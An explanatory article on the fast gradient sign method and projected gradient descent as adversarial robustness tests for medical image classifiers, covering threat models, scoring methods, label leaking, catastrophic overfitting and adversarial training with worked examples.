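# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks as robustness tests for medical AI

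## Adversarial examples and what an attack test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) compute such inputs. Both use the model's own derivatives to choose changes that harm its answer, and keep those changes within a fixed limit. FGSM takes one step, while PGD takes many. Researchers who build AI for medical images often run one or both attacks on a finished model, measure how many images it still classifies correctly, and report the result as the model's robustness.

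FGSM (2014) and PGD (2017) come from general computer vision. They reached medicine in 2018, when Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran PGD against networks that classify retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images (*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*). That year, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved a computer vision algorithm that diagnoses without a clinician's input. In 2024, Dong, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of medical models trained to resist such attacks (*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*).

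### From X-ray to gradient

Take a network that reads chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. Its input is an image of, say, 224 by 224 pixels, which a computer stores as a list x of 50,176 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its output is a pair of raw scores, or logits, one for "pneumothorax" and one for "no finding". The class with the higher logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits a (pneumothorax) and b (no finding) into probabilities that add up to one:

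p(pneumothorax) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose the patient has a pneumothorax and the logits are 2.0 for pneumothorax and 0.0 for "no finding". The probability of pneumothorax is then 0.88, so the prediction is correct. The loss measures how badly the output fits the true label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, here −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the logits were 0.4 and 1.6 instead, the probability of pneumothorax would fall to 0.23, the prediction would change to "no finding", and the loss would rise to 1.46.

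Training calculates how the loss depends on the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss depends on the image. The result, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, has one number for each pixel. A positive number means that slightly brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative number means that slightly darkening it does. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes all 50,176 numbers at once, so the attacks are fast enough to run on a whole test set.

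### What counts as an adversarial example

Write δ for the change to the image, y for the true class and f_c for the logit of class c. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use a definition that combines a wrong answer with a valid image. Together with a limit ε on the size of the change, it gives three conditions for x + δ to be an adversarial example:

- The predicted class is wrong: argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y.
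- The change is within the budget: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- The result is still an image: every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Most work on medical images uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The L-infinity ball of radius ε is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. If ε is 8/255, each pixel of an 8-bit image may change by up to eight grey levels, independently of its neighbours.

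The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 ball limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows one colour value to move across half of its range, or all 3,072 values to move by about 2.3/255 each. Because the same ε allows quite different changes under the two norms, a robustness score can't be interpreted unless the norm is reported with it.

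Attack tests rely on the assumption that no change within the perturbation budget alters the correct answer. Croce and colleagues chose their budgets with this in mind. The assumption is safer for a photograph of a dog than for an image of a faint pneumothorax, because even specialist radiologists disagree about what some images show, as Finlayson and colleagues point out.

### The threat model

Defining a test takes more than a budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness.

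The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a network with two classes, the two are the same on any one image, but the direction of the error still matters. Changing "pneumothorax" to "no finding" could leave a patient untreated, while the reverse could support a false insurance claim. The attacker's capabilities include the norm used to measure the change to the image, the maximum size of that change (the budget), and the point at which the attacker can alter the data. Tests with FGSM and PGD normally assume that the attacker can edit individual pixels of the digital image just before it enters the network.

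A white-box attack uses full access to the model's weights and gradients. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls such access a very strong assumption, made mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Few hospital intruders would have the weights of a commercial product, but a defense that relies on keeping them secret could fail if they leak.

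An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the target. This transfer attack often works because different networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, so a report should describe the substitute. Other black-box attacks query the target repeatedly instead of using a substitute. A model that withstands every possible white-box attack within a budget also withstands every transfer attack within it, but resistance to transfer attacks does not imply resistance to white-box ones.

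### Three scores

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of images whose prediction the attack changes from correct to wrong. The two rates do not generally add up to 100%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by all N test images for accuracy, but for the success rate of an untargeted attack it divides by the M images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

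Suppose the pneumothorax network misreads 10 of 100 X-rays before any attack, so its accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, is 90 percent. An attack then makes it misread 45 of the other 90, and the original 10 stay wrong. The network still reads 45 of the 100 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 45 percent. The attack success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50 percent. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, here 0.90 × 0.50.

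Other papers count successful attacks differently. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) includes every image the model misclassifies after the attack, even if the model also misclassified it before. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every prediction that the attack changes, and notes that this rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. The same attack on the same 100 X-rays therefore yields four numbers, depending on the counting method.

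| Score | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Correct after the attack, out of 100 | 45% |
| Attack success rate, Dong and colleagues (2019) | Turned from right to wrong, out of the 90 correct before | 50% |
| Attack success rate, Curl and colleagues | Wrong after the attack, out of 100 | 55% |
| Attack success rate, Djilani and colleagues | Prediction changed, out of 100 | 45% |

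An attack's success rate can be misleading if it includes images the network would have misclassified anyway. Curl and colleagues tested seven networks on four medical image collections and found that raising ε sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, barely changed the success rate. For white-box attacks on convolutional networks, it stayed between 93.1 and 94.1 percent. They conclude that attack success has little to do with the size of the change. But much of the success they measured was probably error that existed before the attack, because they used networks trained on everyday photographs without fine-tuning them on the medical tasks. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong about 89 percent of the time with no attack at all.

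Counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack removes this problem but leaves a smaller one. As *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes, two models may classify different images correctly, so their attack success rates can describe different sets of images. Readers should want both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, from which they can calculate the success rates.

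The third score, common in medicine, is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Under attack, AUROC can fall well below 0.5, even to 0, because the attack uses the true labels to lower the scores of diseased patients and raise those of healthy ones.

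Robust accuracy can also be low when AUROC under attack is high. For example, a model might score two X-rays with pneumothorax at 0.9 and 0.8, and two without it at 0.2 and 0.1. An attack that moves these scores to 0.48, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% at a threshold of 0.5, because both X-rays with pneumothorax now fall below it. AUROC is still 1 because the ranking is unchanged.

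### Ordinary errors, random noise and worst cases

The 10 X-rays that the network misread at the start are ordinary misdiagnoses. NIST places such errors outside the study of adversarial attacks, and a network can resist attacks and still be inaccurate. For example, a network that answers "no finding" for every patient misses every pneumothorax, but its attack success rate is zero because no change to the image can change its answer. If 80 of 100 patients are healthy, its robust accuracy is 80 percent.

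Scanners add random noise to images and software compresses the files, but nobody chooses these changes to mislead a particular network. Tests for such corruptions report an average over many of them. For example, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports average performance under noise, blur, brightness and contrast shifts, JPEG compression and masked-out patches, and gives separate averages for FGSM and PGD.

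The gap between the average and worst case can be enormous. If every pixel had equal influence on the loss, changing all 50,176 of them in the harmful direction would, to a first approximation, raise the loss about 224 times as much as a typical random pattern of equally large changes, whose effects mostly cancel. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about testing. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it directly.

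### Why the score is an upper bound

An attack's search can also miss a change that would make the model fail. In the strict sense, a model is robust on an image only if it answers correctly for every allowed change, and its robust accuracy is the share of images for which this holds. Nobody can check every change directly. If each pixel of a mid-grey X-ray can move up to eight grey levels up or down, it has 17 possible values, and the number of allowed images has more than 61,000 digits. Cleverer exact methods do not solve the problem, since Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (in practice, intractable at scale) even for networks with a single layer.

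An attack replaces the full check with a search for one counterexample. If it succeeds, the matter is settled for that image, because the adversarial example exists and anyone can feed it to the model. If it fails, an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the ball. The attack can therefore overcount robust images but never undercount them:

worst-case robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack

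In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe every attack result as an upper bound on a model's robustness, with stronger attacks giving tighter bounds. They report that the model misclassifies some images only after thousands of PGD steps. A tester who stopped at 20 steps would have recorded those images as robust.

The same logic applies to AUROC. Many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which is enough to measure robust accuracy but can leave the scores close to the threshold and the AUROC far above its worst-case value.

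Running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image tightens the bound on robust accuracy but does not make it exact. Scionis and colleagues observe that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that even AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, provides no way to tell which. One known cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the search even though adversarial examples still exist.

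Certified methods prove that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's prediction. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares the two and found accuracy under AutoAttack above certified accuracy at every budget, as it must be if the proofs are correct. If 20 of the 100 X-rays were correctly classified and certified, and an attack left 45 correct, the true worst-case accuracy would be between 20 and 45 percent. Certified accuracy is often far below the true worst-case accuracy, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

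Most medical papers report an attack result without a certificate, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. If the measured value is 45 percent, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 45 percent, and confidence in the measurement depends on how thoroughly the attack searched. A measured value of 0 percent is conclusive for the stated budget.

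## The fast gradient sign method

To raise the loss on an X-ray, an attacker must choose how much to change each of its 50,176 pixels, up to a limit of ε per pixel. FGSM computes all of these changes from a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed a theory of why it works, but later measurements have largely contradicted that theory.

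### Why the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and g_i for its value at pixel i. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

L(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only needs to make the sum as large as possible. Because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel independently, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε. If g_i is negative, the best choice is δ_i = −ε. Both cases give δ_i = ε·sign(g_i), and the whole attack is

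x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇_x L(x, y))

According to the approximation, this step raises the loss by ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|). A pixel with a tiny gradient changes by as much as a pixel with a large one. Under an L2 limit, the best step would instead be proportional to the gradient. After the step, the software clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

FGSM finds the worst possible change in the L-infinity ball if the gradient is constant throughout the ball, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It also finds the worst change for a linear two-class model, even though the cross-entropy loss is curved. Such a model computes one logit, z = w·x + b, and the loss rises whenever z moves away from the true class. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that moves z away from the true class, and no other change in the ball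 moves z further.

A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇_x L(x, y_target))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

Either version takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Checking whether the prediction has changed takes another forward pass.

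### A worked example

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. If a linear model's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, their absolute values add up to about 150.5. At ε = 2/255, or 0.0078, FGSM moves the logit by 0.0078 × 150.5, which is about 1.18. An image with a logit of +1 has a probability of 0.73 for the true class. The attack lowers the logit to −0.18 and the probability to 0.46, which makes the prediction wrong even though no colour value has changed by more than two levels out of 255.

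If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 2/255, and all the weights have the same magnitude, the logit typically moves by 0.0078 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.003, while FGSM moves it 388 times as far.

Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that an attacker can move the logit by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is their mean absolute weight. The limit ε applies to each pixel and does not shrink as pixels are added, so many negligible changes can add up to a large one. However, the shift in the logit grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same, and a model trained on larger images may well have smaller weights.

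### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method mainly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout network, one of the stronger designs of the time, misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked digits.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
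| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are large by current standards. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, eight times the 8/255 that *RobustBench* uses. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. That reasoning does not apply to a faint pneumothorax. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to data rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with 8/255.

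They also used the attack in training. A maxout network trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9 percent of attacked digits, compared with 89.4 percent without this training. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error was 86.2 percent when the noise moved every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and 90.4 percent when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε.

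### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Before 2014, researchers had suspected that extreme non-linearity was the cause. Designers build networks from components that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, small changes across its inputs add up, as they do in the worked example.

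Their evidence was partly the success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation. They also found that different models often made the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between making models easy to train and making them resistant to adversarial examples, since resistance would need more non-linearity.

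Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, because some linear models are not vulnerable to them. In their account, the boundary between two classes must also lie close to the data and be tilted relative to it. A small change to an input can then move it across the boundary, even if the classes are far apart.

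*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear theory more directly. Many networks divide their input space into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. They applied it to lines between images and FGSM versions that the network classified differently. Under the strict linear theory, both ends of such a line should lie in the same region.

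The lines in fact crossed many pieces. In one set of normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction of the same length. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM direction crossed no more pieces than a random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested a weaker form of the theory, in which the pieces are separate but have nearly the same slope. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average, which rules out that form too for the networks they tested. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the same lines, so the more resistant networks were more linear, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues had expected.

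FGSM can still work on such networks because it doesn't require linearity. The gradient only has to give the right direction for enough of the pixels, even if it is a poor estimate of how much the loss will rise. The attacks in Sotoudeh and Thakur's sample had all succeeded despite the large gradient errors. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), found no universally accepted explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

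### Where one step fails

The weakness of a single step shows up even with one pixel. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ to that pixel as

L(δ) = 1 − (δ − 0.25)²

and the budget is ε = 1. With no change, the loss is 0.94 and its slope is +0.5. FGSM therefore moves the pixel up by the full budget, to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.44 there, but the actual loss is 0.44, lower than before the attack. The maximum, a loss of 1, is at δ = 0.25, and FGSM has stepped over it.

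With a budget of 0.25, FGSM would have landed exactly on the maximum. A larger budget can therefore make FGSM weaker, although the true worst case never gets milder, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked a normally trained network for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using the one-step method aimed at the least likely class. Accuracy was 30.8 percent when ε was 2 grey levels and 27.2 percent at both 4 and 8, but rose to 29.5 percent at 16. Accuracy that rises with ε is a sign that the attack is overshooting. PGD reduces this problem by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

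The two attacks can give quite different scores for the same model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with a budget of 8 grey levels. The network classified 56.1 percent of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD. They warn that evaluations using only FGSM are not fully reliable, and cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

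The gap between FGSM and PGD is often narrower for small perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues observe that the loss is then often linear enough for both attacks to find similar adversarial examples.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and a network can learn to infer that label from the altered image. In the linear two-class model, for example, the weights are fixed during an attack, so FGSM adds the same pattern, −ε·sign(w), to every image of the first class and the opposite pattern to every image of the second. A classifier that recognises the two patterns can identify the correct class without using the rest of the image.

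Kurakin and colleagues discovered that an ImageNet network they had trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. It classified 76.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.7 percent of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8 grey levels. They call this effect label leaking. It disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that did not use the true label. They therefore advise against using the true label when testing robustness with FGSM, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

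The change of label may not fully prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack had no access to the true labels, and describes it as a natural result of adversarial training.

One-step training is insufficient even when it avoids label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, and its scores showed no leaking. At ε = 8, it classified 74.5 percent of images correctly under the attack used in training. Under the iterative version of that attack, a similarly trained network classified only 3.0 percent correctly, compared with 1.8 percent for a normally trained network, so the training had given almost no protection against the stronger attack.

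Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the one point that FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this by keeping the loss low throughout the ball, as the developer wants, or by curving the loss sharply around each image, so that the gradient leads to a harmless point while dangerous ones remain elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues found this curvature in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.13 for a standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. A small random step before computing the gradient moved the one-step attack out of the curved region and made it considerably stronger.

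### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept returning to FGSM training because it takes less computation than PGD training. Training on PGD examples with N steps needs about N times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could compete with PGD training if each attack started from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 0.00 percent accuracy under a strong PGD attack, while one trained with random starts had 44.01 percent. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69 percent but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for FGSM training with random starts.

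Wong and colleagues also described a failure of plain FGSM training, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The network first gains some real robustness, then suddenly loses it, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero while accuracy under FGSM doubled.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
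|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD examples | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, before the collapse | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, after the collapse | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Judged by FGSM alone, the network with no robustness would look the best of the three.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within ε of it, and the cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They also showed that random starts only postpone the problem, because they work mainly by making the average change to the image smaller. At ε = 10/255 the networks still collapsed. A penalty on misaligned gradients prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

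Later explanations of catastrophic overfitting resemble label leaking. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that after the collapse the FGSM change carries information about the label, which the network uses to classify the image. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the change to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. One of their collapsed networks, trained with random starts, scored 76.62 percent under FGSM and 0.00 percent under PGD. Fine-tuning on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to recur. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network also almost completely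 forgets features that several classes share.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 percent. Pan then moved step by step from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its level along the whole path, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to regain its robustness.

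Weak iterative attacks also failed to reveal the collapse. Accuracy rose to 86 percent under three small PGD steps, but ten steps defeated the network, so adding a few steps does not necessarily fix the weakness of FGSM.

Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. A stronger one-step training method combined with this reset reached 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.49 percent for the best multi-step method tested. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, but Pan calculates that with so few runs the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53 percent. One-step training can produce real robustness, but a test with FGSM cannot show whether it has. All these experiments used everyday photographs, and the perturbation budget at which collapse begins varies with the data, so a developer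 who trains a medical model this way has to check for collapse with a stronger attack.

### FGSM as a screen

Suppose the pneumothorax network reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and FGSM at ε = 2/255 changes its prediction on 30 of those 90. Its robust accuracy at that budget is then at most 60 percent. If the developer required 70 percent, one backward pass per image is enough to show that the network fails. The PGD attack that Wong and colleagues used, with 50 steps and 10 random starts, would have needed 500 passes per image. FGSM examples also tend to fool other networks more often than examples from iterative attacks do, which makes them useful for transfer attacks.

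An FGSM screen can also reveal a faulty test. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on unaltered images is a sign of label leaking, and accuracy that rises with ε is a sign of overshooting. If PGD leaves more X-rays correctly classified than FGSM does at the same ε, the PGD settings are probably wrong.

The 60 X-rays that survived still need a stronger attack, because FGSM may have stepped over the changes that would defeat them.

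## Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many small steps. Whenever a step moves the image outside the L-infinity ball that sets the budget, PGD returns it to the nearest point inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues popularised PGD as a robustness test in 2017 and also used it to train networks on images that the attack had altered.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For an image x with true class y, the attack runs as follows:

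1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives the starting point x_0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point x_t, and move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign: z = x_t + α·sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)).
3. Project z onto the set of allowed images. The result is x_{t+1}.
4. Check the prediction at x_{t+1}. If it is wrong, the attack has succeeded. If not, keep the point if its loss is the highest so far.
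5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
6. Start again from a new random point, until no restarts remain.

Step 4 is a later refinement. Mądry and colleagues used the last point of each run. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a version that records the best point and returns to it whenever it halves the step size.

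The projection in step 3 sounds harder than it is. The L-infinity ball limits each pixel separately, so the nearest allowed image is the one in which every pixel has moved to its own nearest allowed value. For pixel i, that value is

x_{t+1,i} = min(1, x_i + ε, max(0, x_i − ε, z_i))

The projection clips each pixel value. The table shows one step for three pixels, in grey levels from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 4.

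| Original value | Allowed range | Before the step | Sign of gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | + | 131 | 128 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | − | −3 | 0 |
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 249 | − | 245 | 245 |

The projection limits the pixel that started at 120 to a change of ε, stops the dark one at black, and leaves the bright one where the step put it. The allowed range is always measured from the original image, so no pixel can change by more than ε in total, however many steps the attack takes.

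PGD needs a different kind of step for other norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain that under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the steepest step changes only one pixel, so ordinary PGD is very slow.

PGD's smaller steps let it maximize the one-pixel loss on which FGSM failed, L(δ) = 1 − (δ − 0.25)² with ε = 1. If PGD starts at δ = 0 with α = 0.25, the slope is +0.5, so it moves to δ = 0.25, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1. The slope and its sign are both zero there, so PGD stays at that point for all remaining steps. FGSM jumped to δ = 1 and ended with a loss of 0.44.

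That step size happened to divide the distance to the peak exactly. From a random start at −0.9, the same attack moves to −0.65, −0.40, −0.15, 0.10 and 0.35, then alternates between 0.10 and 0.35 without reaching the peak at 0.25. The losses at those two points are 0.9775 and 0.99, so an attack that keeps its best point ends with a loss of 0.99. A smaller α would end closer to the peak but would need more steps. Croce and Hein list the fixed step size among the weaknesses of PGD because it does not guarantee convergence even on well-behaved problems.

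### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already introduced an almost identical attack, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They applied FGSM repeatedly in steps of one grey level and clipped the image after each step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, enough to reach the edge of the ball with modest computation. Against an ImageNet network, the method produced better adversarial examples than FGSM at budgets below 48 grey levels, but did not improve at larger budgets.

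Unlike the basic iterative method, which runs once from the unaltered image, PGD starts at a random point and can run many times. Without a random start, every run would follow the same path, so restarting would be useless. A random start can also move the attack away from a misleading gradient at the original image, such as one caused by the sharp curvature that Tramèr and colleagues found after one-step training.

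Papers do not always distinguish PGD from the basic iterative method. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack software, lists the random start as an on/off setting of PGD. A researcher who turns it off is running the basic iterative method, even if they report it as PGD.

### Training as a min–max problem

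Mądry and colleagues describe attack and defence with one formula. Write θ for the network's weights:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that gives each image the highest loss. The outer part is training, which searches for the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no adversarial example could exist within the budget, so Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee. But it would hold only if the true inner maximum could be computed, and PGD may find a lower value.

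Adversarial training follows directly from the formula. For each batch of training images, the developer

- runs PGD against the network with its current weights,
- replaces each image with its attacked version but keeps the correct label, and
- updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

The attack on the next batch uses the updated network, so the adversarial examples change as the network learns. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 grey levels each at ε = 8. They used no restarts because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch. FGSM training uses the same formula but replaces the inner search with a single step.

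The weight update uses the gradient at one attacked image, although the aim is to lower the worst loss over the whole ball. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and exactly one change maximises it, the gradient at that change is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, because common network components make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that each update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example it uses, and the loss on attacked images did fall steadily during their training runs.

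Another gap appears when several changes to the input tie for the worst. Suppose changes A and B both give a loss of 1, and a small update to the weights lowers the loss at A to 0.9 but raises it at B to 1.1. Training on A alone then raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this possibility and a proposed remedy, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to try adversarial training, but the evidence that it works has to come from attacks on the trained network.

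Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, some gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. They argue that a boundary separating whole balls has to be more complicated than one separating single points. Their main CIFAR-10 network was a standard design widened tenfold. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 95.2 percent of unaltered images and 3.5 percent of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. After PGD training, it correctly classified 87.3 percent and 45.8 percent, respectively.

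### The case for PGD as a universal attack

An attack finds only an upper bound on robustness, so a test with PGD is useful only if other attacks would not do much better. Mądry and colleagues argued that among attacks that use only gradients, called first-order attacks, none would. Their argument has four steps:

1. The loss has many separate local maxima inside the ball.
2. The losses at these maxima are nearly equal.
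3. Other first-order attacks will therefore not find much higher losses than PGD does.
4. A network that resists PGD therefore resists all first-order attacks.

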